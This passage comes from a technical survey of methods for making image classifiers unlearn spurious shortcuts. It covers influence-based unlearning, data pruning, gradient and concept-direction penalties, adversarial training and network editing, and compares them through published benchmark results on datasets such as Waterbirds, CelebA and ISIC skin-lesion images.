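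new weights = old weights + the sum over pairs of H⁻¹[∇L(c) − ∇L(c̄)].

In the example, the change is (−0.2, −0.2) − (−0.5, 0.5) = (0.3, −0.7), which strengthens the bird weight and weakens the background weight.

The update does not require the training data if the pairs come from elsewhere. In one test on coloured digits, deleting harmful training examples took 36.9 seconds and raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7%. Using external pairs took 0.06 seconds and reached 90.4%. The faster version does not rank training examples. The influence scores help explain where a bias came from, but removing it this way requires only a known attribute and suitable pairs.

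On CelebA, Chen and colleagues could not simply change the gender of a face. They paired photographs of different people with the same hair label, opposite gender and otherwise similar attributes. For hair colour, they report:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Bias B | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.4% | 94.9% | 0.421 | – |
| Group DRO | 84.4% | 92.9% | 0.321 | 28,860 |
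| FMD | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0.072 | 191 |

The difference in time matters to someone who already has a trained network, since FMD starts from one. The difference in bias is less impressive, because the same matching procedure produced both the pairs used for unlearning and those used to measure bias. FMD also updated only the last layer, which makes it close to refitting the head on balanced data, as DFR does. The CelebA comparison omits DFR, so it does not show how much the influence calculation adds.

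The influence formula and the bound that Warnecke and colleagues proved both assume a convex loss. Restricting the update to the last layer meets this condition if the linear head is suitably regularised. When Chen and colleagues updated three layers instead of one on coloured digits, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 61.5% and the time rose from under 4 seconds to 496 seconds.

The main practical obstacle to using FMD is constructing counterfactual pairs. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, left FMD out of their CelebA experiment because they saw no straightforward way to do this. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) also gives a reason to doubt approximate deletion. It tested two methods, an influence-based update and 70 further passes through the data without the examples containing the spurious pattern. On all three datasets,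 the spurious correlation remained about as strong as before. Rare patterns may be a special case, but the result shows why it is necessary to test whether a model still relies on the shortcut after deletion.

### Choosing which examples to delete

Influence estimates can also identify examples to delete before retraining from scratch, which avoids approximating the new weights. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) estimate how much each training example helps or hurts the prediction for each validation image. They average these effects within each group, combine the averages with more weight on groups with a higher loss, and delete the training examples whose combined score is negative.

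D3M needs group labels only on the validation set. On the task of classifying CelebA faces as young or old, it reached 75.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 68.5% for subsampling, which deleted 2.4 times as many images. However, estimating how each training image affects predictions takes a lot of computation, because Jain and colleagues typically use 100 models, each trained on half of the data. A second version, Auto-D3M, needs no group labels because it finds validation images whose predictions depend on an unusual set of training examples and treats them as a group. It reached 76.0% worst-group accuracy on the same task.

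Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, propose a simpler rule based on each example's difficulty, which they measure by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label early in training. In one experiment, they drew a line through 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class, or 2% of that class. The network learned to ignore the line when they chose the 100 easiest images, but when they chose the 100 hardest, it assigned almost every test image of another class to the first class if the image contained the line.

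A likely explanation is that the network can classify an easy image by its core feature, so the line adds little. On a hard image, the line reduces the loss much more. Mulchandani and Kim found a similar pattern in a task where 10% of the men in the training photographs wore glasses and none of the women did. Removing the hardest tenth of the photographs with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing the easiest 97% did not help.

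How to apply the rule depends on the strength of the shortcut:

- If the shortcut is weak, examples with the spurious attribute occur at every level of difficulty. One can prune the hardest examples of each class without knowing which of them contain the attribute.
- If it is strong, it makes the aligned examples easy, so the hardest examples are mostly conflicting ones. Pruning those would reinforce the shortcut. One must therefore use group labels on the training set and prune the hardest examples within the aligned groups.

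This explains an apparent conflict with JTT, which gives hard examples more weight instead of deleting them. JTT suits a strong shortcut, because hard examples then tend to conflict with the shortcut, while unlabelled pruning suits a weak one. Someone who does not know the shortcut cannot easily tell which case applies, and the wrong choice could do harm. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that pruning algorithms designed to save computation can produce highly biased classifiers.

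### When a group is empty

None of these methods can balance the original ISIC data, because no malignant image has a coloured patch. Reweighting would divide by a group size of zero, and subsampling to the smallest group would leave nothing. Group DRO can only use the three groups that exist. The rule "a patch means benign, otherwise examine the lesion" gives the right answer for every patched image, so no choice of weights, including JTT's, penalises it.

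Le and colleagues refitted the head of their ResNet-18 on group-balanced data and tested it on ISIC, using inserted patches for the missing group:

| Head | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Refitted | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.51, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose even more, so the drop in accuracy from adding a patch grew from 20 points to 24. The model also misclassified more benign lesions without a patch. The refitted head seems to have become more likely to classify any lesion as malignant, without becoming less sensitive to patches.

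One alternative is to delete all 8,973 benign images with patches, leaving 10,325 benign and 2,506 malignant images. This removes the correlation, but a network that never sees a patch in training can still perform poorly on images that contain one, as Nauta and colleagues' second classifier did.

Filling the empty group requires new or edited photographs. Patches appear in 46.5% of the benign images, so pasting them into about 1,165 malignant images would make them equally common in both classes. However, if only malignant images have pasted patches, the network could learn a new shortcut by recognising the sharp edges left by pasting. Replacing the original patches in benign images with pasted ones would reduce that risk. The pasted patches should also not cover the lesion.

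### Simple balancing against complex methods

The original scores for these methods are a poor basis for comparing them, because later papers report different results for the same method. The table gives worst-group accuracies from Jain and colleagues (2024) and Mulchandani and Kim (2025). In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "never", which are common in contradictions.

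| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, 2024 | Waterbirds, 2025 | MultiNLI, 2024 | MultiNLI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 57.9% | 74.8% | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| Reweighting | training, validation | 81.2% | – | 68.4% | – |
| Subsampling | training, validation | 85.5% | – | 67.8% | – |
| Group DRO | training, validation | 72.5% | 86.0% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| JTT | validation | 63.6% | 86.7% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
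| DFR | balanced set for the head | 89.0% | 90.2% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| D3M | validation | 87.2% | – | 76.0% | – |
| Data pruning | training | – | 90.9% | – | 75.9% |

On Waterbirds, JTT's score differs by 23 points between the two papers, and even standard training's score differs by 17. These differences are larger than most gaps between methods within either paper, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better. DFR's setup also differed, with the head fitted on validation data in the 2024 paper and on training data in the 2025 paper.

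The claim that simple balancing rivals complex methods holds up reasonably well for images. In the 2024 comparison, subsampling beat Group DRO on Waterbirds and roughly matched the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues first reported. For hair colour on CelebA, both forms of balancing scored about 88%, compared with 90.6% for Group DRO and 45.9% for standard training. But on MultiNLI, balancing barely improved on standard training, while Group DRO gained more than ten points.

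Jain and colleagues also object that balancing requires group labels for the whole training set, can discard much of that set, and can lower accuracy on data where the original correlation still holds. The lower accuracy matters less if the correlation is expected to disappear once the model is deployed.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) balanced their training data by repeating examples from rare groups. One of their tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays when the diagnosis correlated with the patient's sex. They also tested training objectives that separate disease information from the spurious attribute within the representation. The best models combined such an objective with balanced data. They removed the shortcut more reliably than balancing alone, with a similar amount of computation.

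## Unlearning through an added training penalty

Balancing the data weakens a shortcut by making it a poor predictor of the label. Researchers can also leave the data as it is and change the quantity that training minimises:

prediction loss + λ × penalty.

The penalty measures how much the network uses the spurious attribute, and λ sets its weight. Most of these methods fine-tune a network that has already learned the shortcut. Some work even when a group is empty. On ISIC, for example, training can penalise the use of the coloured patch on benign images, even though no malignant image has one.

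### Penalising the input gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a penalty, usually abbreviated RRR, that needs a mask for each image. The mask A is 1 at pixels that should not matter and 0 everywhere else. RRR then shrinks the input gradient inside the mask. (The input gradient shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's output.) For an image with D pixel values and K classes, the penalty is

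the sum over all pixels d of [A_d × ∂(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/∂x_d]²,

where p₁ to p_K are the predicted class probabilities.

A small example is a logistic regression with one input for the bird and one for the background. Both inputs are 1 for a waterbird on water, and the mask covers only the background. With two classes, the derivative in the formula equals the background weight times (1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability of "waterbird".

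| Bird weight | Background weight | p | Prediction loss | Derivative for background | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.69 × (1 − 1.60) = −0.41 | 0.17 |
| 1.38 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Both models have the same prediction loss. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.39 for the model that uses the background and 0.22 for the model that ignores it, so training favours the second model.

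Ross and colleagues use log probabilities because these worked best. A likely reason is that the gradient of an ordinary probability shrinks as a model becomes more confident. If both weights in the first row grew fivefold, that gradient would fall from 0.11 to 0.003, even though the model would rely on the background as much as before. The derivative in the formula would grow in magnitude from 0.41 to 3.4.

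The penalty weight λ is hard to choose because an ordinary validation set usually contains the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty term is about as large as the prediction loss. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ left the model guessing.

*Right for the Right Reasons* tests its penalty, RRR, on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without the penalty, a small network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images. When a mask marked the squares and RRR penalised the network for relying on them, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as the network achieves on ordinary digits.

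The penalty can work with masks for only a few images. On a simpler dataset of coloured squares, masks for 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to switch the network to a different rule, provided that every training batch included some of the masked images. Ross and colleagues also describe a version without human-made masks. It trains a model, masks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains another model with the penalty applied to those inputs, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but some later models went back to using the decoy squares.

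### Penalising a contribution score

RRR takes a lot of computation because training has to compute the gradient of a gradient. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh et al., 2019) avoids this with contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). As an image passes through the network, CDEP splits each layer's activations into a part β that comes from a chosen region and a part γ that comes from everything else. At the last layer, the two parts add up to the network's score. The penalty is the distance between β and a target value, which is zero if the region is an artefact.

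In the logistic regression above, the first model's score for a waterbird on water is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.38, so β for the background is 0.69. Because CDEP computes β during the forward pass, it needs only slightly more memory than standard training. According to Rieger and colleagues, even the simplest gradient penalties more than double the memory.

They applied CDEP to the coloured patches in ISIC. A program marked the patches by looking for regions whose colour differed from skin, and the researchers then fine-tuned the last layers of a VGG16. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one. On test images without patches, the results were:

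| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard, all images | 0.87 |
| Standard, without the patched images | 0.88 |
| RRR | 0.75 |
| CDEP | 0.89 |

CDEP's advantage is small, and the scores don't measure whether a patch would still make the network classify a melanoma as benign. Pasting patches into malignant images, as Nauta and colleagues did, would have tested that. RRR's low score is also hard to interpret, because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and kept them from searching more widely for good settings. Pahde and colleagues later compared the two penalties in *Reveal to Revise* and got more consistent results with RRR.

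### Why masks fail for a colour shift

A mask can separate a shortcut from the relevant feature only when the two occupy different pixels, as a patch and a lesion do. It cannot separate a digit's colour from its shape. Brightness, blur and scanner noise pose the same problem, because a mask for any of them would have to cover the whole image, and the penalty would then discourage the network from responding to anything in it.

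Rieger and colleagues tested this case with digits that each had their own colour in training and inverted colours in testing. Random guessing would score 10%. Standard training and RRR both scored 0.2%, since a network that relies on colour is almost always wrong on these test images. CDEP reached 31.0%. The researchers penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, instead of masking a region, and left combinations of pixels unpenalised. This solution depends on that special property of colour, and 31% is still low for a task as easy as reading digits.

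### RR-ClArC: penalising a concept direction

A concept direction does not need a location. Researchers fit it from images labelled only by whether they contain the artefact, so it can stand for a brightness change as easily as for a band-aid. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, use it in a penalty called Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC):

penalty = (∇ₐf · h)².

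Here a is the representation at a chosen layer, f is the output computed from it, and h is the concept direction. The product ∇ₐf · h is the rate at which the output changes as the representation moves along h, so when the penalty is zero, a small step along h does not change the output. The layers up to the chosen one stay frozen during fine-tuning, because h would stop matching the artefact if they changed. The artefact therefore remains encoded at that layer, and only the later layers learn to ignore it.

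The result depends on the choice of h. In the earlier two-unit example, a band-aid raised unit 1 by one and brightness raised both units. The gradient of a linear head is its weight vector w, so the penalty is (w · h)². If h is the classifier's direction (1, −1), the weights (0.5, 0.5) incur no penalty, although a band-aid still raises the score by 0.5. If h is the pattern-based direction (1, 0), the same weights incur a penalty of 0.25, which disappears only when the weight on unit 1 is zero.

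Dreyer and colleagues confirmed on a VGG16 that the pattern-based direction is closer to the artefact's true effect, and found that it also gave the highest accuracy after correction.

They tested the penalty on four shortcuts. Three were planted in a single class: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a timestamp in ImageNet photographs, and a message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values in skin images, which is hardly visible. The fourth was already in CelebA, where people with visible collars are less often blond. The comparison included ordinary fine-tuning, RRR and two relatives of the new method. Augmentive ClArC adds the artefact's direction to the representations during fine-tuning, and projective ClArC suppresses it when the model is used. For the VGG16, accuracy in per cent on images without and with the artefact was:

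| Method | Hand X-rays | Skin lesions | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| RRR | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| Projective ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| Augmentive ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

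(For CelebA, the first figure comes from the ordinary test set and the second from its images with collars.)

RRR did not help with the brightness shortcut, where its mask had to cover the whole X-ray. Across the four datasets and three network designs, RR-ClArC had the best accuracy on images with the artefact in eleven of twelve cases and tied for best in the other. But it did not always remove the shortcut completely, and on skin lesions the VGG16's accuracy still fell by 17 points when the hidden message was present. The correction can also reduce accuracy on clean images. For an EfficientNet on skin lesions, it fell from 84.2% to 78.7%, probably because the direction overlapped with useful features.

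Dreyer and colleagues also ran TCAV on the corrected networks. For the VGG16 with RR-ClArC, a small step along h raised the class score for between 49% and 54% of the artefact images, close to the ideal of 50%. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because TCAV tests the same direction that training penalised. It also doesn't measure how much the score changes.

RR-ClArC can restrict the correction to one class. The timestamp had been added artificially to pictures of tench, a kind of fish, but features that detect digits also help to recognise a digital clock or a scoreboard. When the penalty covered only the score for "tench", accuracy on the clock-like classes stayed about the same. Both related methods lowered it, and so did RR-ClArC when the penalty covered every class. Training a VGG16 took about 20% longer than usual with RR-ClArC, compared with 73% longer with RRR.

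### Training against an adversary

Adversarial unlearning tries to remove the attribute from the representation itself. It adds a second head, the adversary, which predicts the attribute from the same representation that the main head uses to predict the label. The layers that produce the representation, together called the encoder, learn to make the adversary fail. Each round of training has three parts:

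1. Update the main head to predict the label better.
2. Update the adversary to predict the attribute better.
3. Update the encoder to reduce label loss − λ × attribute loss, which helps the main head and hinders the adversary.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary allows a single backward pass to train them against each other. The layer leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number in the backward pass. The method needs an attribute label for every training image, but no masks or concept directions. Xu and colleagues use a variant in which the adversary receives a masked image instead of the representation, so the masking network learns to hide the unwanted feature.

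Raising the adversary's loss does not guarantee that the attribute has been removed. An adversary that always gives the wrong value a high probability has a very high loss, yet reversing its answers would recover the attribute perfectly. Turning a Blind Eye (TABE), a method from 2019, therefore uses a confusion loss that is lowest when the adversary gives every value of the attribute equal probability. For two values, the confusion loss is 0.69 when the adversary's probabilities are 50% and 50%, and 2.31 when they are 99% and 1%, whichever value is correct.

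### Surgical markings and rulers

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, applied adversarial unlearning to the pen marks that had misled a commercial skin-cancer network. They obtained photographs of the same 130 lesions, with and without marks, from the researchers who had tested that network. The network and its data were proprietary, so they could not retrain it and instead created a similar shortcut in the ISIC data. They removed every marked benign image and added 20 altered copies of each marked malignant one. In a second experiment, they did much the same with rulers, which they also pasted onto the unmarked test photographs.

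They compared three kinds of adversary on an EfficientNet. Learning Not to Learn (LNTL) uses gradient reversal with an extra term to reduce the shared information between representation and attribute. TABE uses the confusion loss, and a hybrid called CLGR combines that loss with gradient reversal. The AUCs, averaged over six training runs, were:

| Method | Pen marks: plain images | Pen marks: marked images | Rulers: plain images | Rulers: images with rulers |
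|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| LNTL | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| TABE | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| CLGR | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best method closed about three fifths of the gap between plain and marked images, and about three quarters of the gap for images with rulers, with almost no drop in performance on plain images. Since each pair of photographs shows the same lesion, the remaining gap comes from the marks and rulers. Some of it may be due to having any object on the skin, as in the tests with pasted patches.

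The ranking of the methods is less certain because LNTL and CLGR differed by 0.008 on marked images, while their results varied by more than 0.02 between runs. The test set also has only 23 melanomas. The researchers had to label every ruler by hand and check the pen-mark labels that a colour filter had produced.

Bissoto and colleagues had earlier used LNTL with seven adversaries for seven artefacts at once, and concluded that the method was not ready for this task. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suggest that the adversaries may have interfered with one another. Their own results were mixed when they tried to unlearn the camera, using image size as a stand-in, and tested the models on photographs from other sources. On a Korean test set, TABE raised one network's AUC from 0.768 to 0.857 but lowered another's from 0.704 to 0.617.

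### What a defeated adversary leaves behind

An adversary can fail to predict an attribute because the representation no longer encodes it, or because the adversary is too simple to detect it. Suppose the representation encodes the background only through whether two numbers are equal, as the core feature is encoded in Dolgova and colleagues' dataset. A linear adversary then does no better than chance, even though checking whether the numbers match always reveals the background.

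Müller and Berens provide evidence that this happens to some degree. After adversarial training on three datasets, they used a different kind of classifier to predict each image's attribute from the 30 images with the most similar representations. On test data where guessing would score 50%, the classifier scored 59%, 69% and 76%. Without the adversary, it scored 80%, 85% and 84%, so adversarial training had removed some but not all of the information.

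A strong correlation between attribute and label creates another problem, because anything that predicts the label then also predicts the attribute. Suppose a disease and the patient's sex match in 95% of the training images, with both sexes and both diagnoses equally common. A representation that contains only the true diagnosis lets the adversary guess the patient's sex correctly 95% of the time. Compare it with a representation that contains nothing at all:

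| Representation contains | Label loss | Attribute loss | Label loss − λ × attribute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the diagnosis | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20λ |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 − 0.69λ |

For λ above about 1.4, the empty representation has the lower total, so training would favour a model that has lost information about the disease as well as the shortcut. This conflict disappears on balanced data. The diagnosis then does not help predict the patient's sex, so the attribute loss in the first row rises to 0.69 and the representation with the diagnosis always has the lower total. Lu and Ji's approach of making the attribute harder to predict within each class also avoids the conflict, since the diagnosis cannot help distinguish between patients who share it.

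In Müller and Berens's chest X-ray task, the adversarial model without rebalancing got worse once the match between disease and sex exceeded 90%, while the version with rebalanced data stayed stable up to 98%. This fits the calculation, although it is only one dataset. On handwritten digits with a 95% match, adversarial training caused no such drop in performance.

### The 2026 disentanglement benchmark

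Müller and Berens compared adversarial training with methods that divide the representation into two parts, one for the label and one for the attribute. Each part has its own head, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the parts. They tried three penalties:

- Distance correlation measures whether images that lie far apart in one part also tend to lie far apart in the other. It is zero only if the parts are independent.
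- MINE trains an additional network to estimate the mutual information between the parts, meaning how much one reveals about the other.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the overall distributions of values in the two parts.

The three tasks were to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with stroke thickness as the spurious attribute; to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the attribute; and to detect deposits called drusen in retinal scans, with an artificial noise pattern as the attribute. Attribute and label matched in 95% of the training images, but in only 5% of the images in the hardest test. The table gives the AUC on that test in per cent, followed by the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy in predicting the attribute from the part meant for the label, where 50 is ideal.

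| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88 / 80 | 46 / 85 | 74 / 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 / 84 | 84 / 67 | 90 / 80 |
| Adversary | 96 / 59 | 64 / 69 | 93 / 76 |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 96 / 55 | 72 / 61 | 92 / 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 64 | 49 / 76 | 88 / 77 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 / 52 | 85 / 54 | 98 / 55 |
| MINE | 98 / 48 | 85 / 52 | 97 / 53 |
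| MINE + rebalancing | 97 / 52 | 84 / 50 | 97 / 54 |
| MMD | 91 / 72 | 49 / 82 | 82 / 88 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 / 98 | 77 / 60 | 93 / 96 |

The evidence that the best combinations predict better than rebalancing alone is modest. Adding a distance correlation penalty to rebalancing raised the score by one point on digits, one on chest X-rays and eight on retinal scans, but the retinal scores for rebalancing varied by about nine points between training runs. Adding an adversary lowered the score on chest X-rays from 84 to 72.

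The benefit to the representation is much clearer. With rebalancing alone, the nearest-neighbour classifier still predicted stroke thickness correctly for 84% of the digits, even though the AUC was 97. With distance correlation added, the classifier did little better than chance on all three tasks.

MMD did poorly on this measure, and the researchers suggest that it may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that the penalty does not require the two parts to be independent. Their MMD is about zero whenever they have the same distribution, even if one is an exact copy of the other.

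MINE did about as well without rebalancing as distance correlation did with it, but took much longer to train. On chest X-rays, MINE took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing and 2 for rebalancing alone. On digits, it took more than eight hours.

How much these methods helped depended on how strongly the attribute correlated with the label. On digits, none did much better than standard training until the two matched in more than 85% of the training images. When they matched in 98%, the best methods raised the AUC by 25 to 30 points.

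## Editing or pruning a trained network

Researchers can edit a trained network instead of retraining it, either by changing or deleting some of its weights or by inserting a step that alters its representation. Editing usually takes little compute, and it is useful when researchers discover a shortcut only after training. It assumes that the shortcut sits in parts of the network that they can change without harming the rest, such as a direction in the representation, a few units or a set of connections.

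### Projective ClArC: suppressing a direction

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced class artifact compensation (ClArC) in two versions. The projective version works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and fit a concept direction h for the artefact, scaled to length 1.
2. Average the representations of images without the artefact to get a reference point z.
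3. After the chosen layer, insert a step that replaces each representation a with a − [h · (a − z)] h.
4. Run the network with all its weights unchanged.

The inserted step gives every image the same value along h, so the later layers can no longer use differences in that direction. If the next layer is a linear head with weights w, the step has the same effect as changing the constant term and replacing w with w − (w · h) h, which has no component along h.

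Anders and colleagues describe it as a "strong assumption" that all other concepts lie at right angles to h. The earlier two-unit example breaks this assumption, because a band-aid moves the representation along (1, 0) and brightness moves it along (1, 1). With z as the average of the two clean images, the projection gives:

| Image | Original | Projected along (1, 0) | Projected along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
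| A, dark, no band-aid | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B, bright, no band-aid | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| C, dark, band-aid | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| D, bright, band-aid | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |

No single direction both removes the band-aid's effect and leaves the clean images unchanged. Projecting along the pattern-based direction (1, 0) makes C identical to A and D identical to B, so the band-aid has no effect, but it also moves the clean images to positions that may differ from those the later layers were trained on. Projecting along the classifier's direction (1, −1) leaves the clean images unchanged but, as before, turns a band-aid into extra brightness.

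Anders and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet using an artefact in the class "stole", a kind of shawl. Many photographs in this class show the shawl on a mannequin. They added the direction for "mannequin head" to the representations of images from 100 classes. On a scale where each image's largest output is 1, the average output for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the output for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. After projection, the two outputs were 0.87 and 0.11.

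This test is partly circular, because the projection removes the same direction the researchers added. They also used attribution maps to check what the direction represented. For the mannequin head, the maps were convincing at a late layer. The result was worse for rounded image corners, another artefact of the same class. All the photographs with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the direction mixed the corners with the stole. At the late layer, projection mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the relevance of the corners increased.

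*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out another weakness, which is that the projection applies to all classes, although a concept that is spurious for one class may be a core feature of another. Both problems may have contributed to projective ClArC's poor accuracy on CelebA in the comparison by Dreyer and colleagues.

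### Augmentive ClArC: adding the artefact to every class

Augmentive ClArC uses the same formula, but z is the average representation of images with the artefact, so the step adds the artefact instead of removing it. During fine-tuning, the step applies to a random share of images from every class. The artefact then no longer indicates a particular class, and the later layers learn to ignore it. As with RR-ClArC, the layers up to the chosen one stay frozen.

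Augmentative ClArC can represent a group that has no training examples without editing any photographs. On ISIC, it could add the direction for a coloured patch to the representations of malignant lesions. Anders and colleagues count only augmentative ClArC as unlearning, because projective ClArC suppresses the artefact without adapting the weights.

They first tested the idea on handwritten digits, giving a fifth of the training images of one digit a distinctive colour. When they gave every test image that colour, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%. After fine-tuning with coloured images of all the digits, every network scored close to its usual 99%.

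On ImageNet, they added concept directions to the representations in half of the cases. Compared with plain fine-tuning, accuracy was no lower on ordinary images and much higher when the artefact's direction was added. This test has the same circularity as the one for projection. Attribution maps showed that, for a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas, a kind of flute, the network still relied on part of the pattern after fine-tuning. The direction may have captured the pattern poorly because the pattern's appearance varied from picture to picture.

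### Editing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change one weight in the classifier head. They treat the spurious attribute as a hidden class that the network can recognise:

1. Copy the network, replace its head with one that predicts the attribute, such as water or land, and train only the new head.
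2. Score every weight in the new head by how strongly its connection responds to the attribute and how much the loss depends on it. The score favours connections that respond to few other classes.
3. Find the highest-scoring weight, and change the weight in the same position in the original head.

If w holds the head's weights for a class and w_j is the chosen weight, the new value is

r × [−(‖w‖² − w_j² + 1) / w_j] + (1 − r) × w_j,

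where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and r, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the edit. At r = 1, the new decision boundary is at right angles to the old one.

This can reverse the sign of the unit's weight instead of only removing the unit's influence on the head. Suppose a class has two weights, 0.5 and 1, and the method edits the first. At r = 1, the new weight is −(1.25 − 0.25 + 1)/0.5 = −4, so the unit counts strongly against the class. The weight is zero at about r = 0.11 and negative at any larger r.

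The results are worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs with different furniture and objects in the background.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.3% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Single-weight editing | 93.2% | 84.9% | 78.3% |

These are large gains for such a small edit, but they do not show that the shortcut depends on one weight. On CelebA, the best r was 65%, which by the formula reverses the sign of any weight smaller than about 1.4. Weights in a head with about 2,000 inputs are rarely that large, so the edit probably reversed the weight's sign and made the unit offset other units that also encode gender.

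Hakemi and colleagues used 202,599 images labelled by gender to find the weight for CelebA, and 16,788 images to find it for Waterbirds, although they describe their method as free of group labels. Their rule for choosing r also requires group labels on some images, because it stops the search when a different group becomes the worst.

The method works less well when features overlap. In a test on a network that distinguished odd handwritten digits from even ones, the researchers tried to remove one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, and they attribute the failure to the features 3 shares with 8.

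### Sparse autoencoders

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so switching one off can remove a core feature along with the shortcut. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these responses. It is a small network that expands a representation into a larger set of units, most of them inactive for any given image, and then reconstructs the original representation from them. Training minimises

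reconstruction error + λ × [sum of the absolute activations of the new units],

where the second term keeps most of the units at or near zero.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use one to edit image classifiers:

1. Train the autoencoder on representations from the layer before the head. This requires no attribute labels.
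2. On a small set of images labelled for the spurious attribute, measure how strongly each new unit's activation correlates with the attribute.
3. Set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero.
4. Reconstruct the representation and pass it to the unchanged head.

They tested as few as 50 labelled images, 25 from each of two groups in the same class. For ISIC, these were benign lesions with and without a patch, so the method does not need malignant lesions with patches. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

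| Method | Labelled images | ResNet-50, ISIC | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | AlexNet, ISIC | AlexNet, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 33.5 | 67.9 | 38.6 | 20.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 50 | 74.3 | 81.8 | 51.6 | 45.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 100 | 74.9 | 83.3 | 52.8 | 41.2 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 100 | 20.6 | 78.4 | 47.0 | 58.4 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 800 | 73.0 | 83.4 | 66.1 | 57.0 |

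For the ResNet-50, the autoencoder method with 50 labels did about as well as Deep Feature Reweighting with 800. It has an advantage when labels are scarce because it uses them only to rank units, whereas Deep Feature Reweighting has to fit a whole head. The results for AlexNet, an older and simpler network, are much weaker. On Waterbirds, Deep Feature Reweighting beat the autoencoder method with any number of labels. The test set had only 100 images per group, so small differences mean little.

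Ahsan and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply when they switched off the first few units, then stayed about level until they had switched off more than 70%. They take this as a sign that the autoencoder reliably separates the shortcut from the core features. The result also suggests that the prediction depends on a minority of the units, which makes it easier to switch off a few without harm.

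### Scoring and switching off single units

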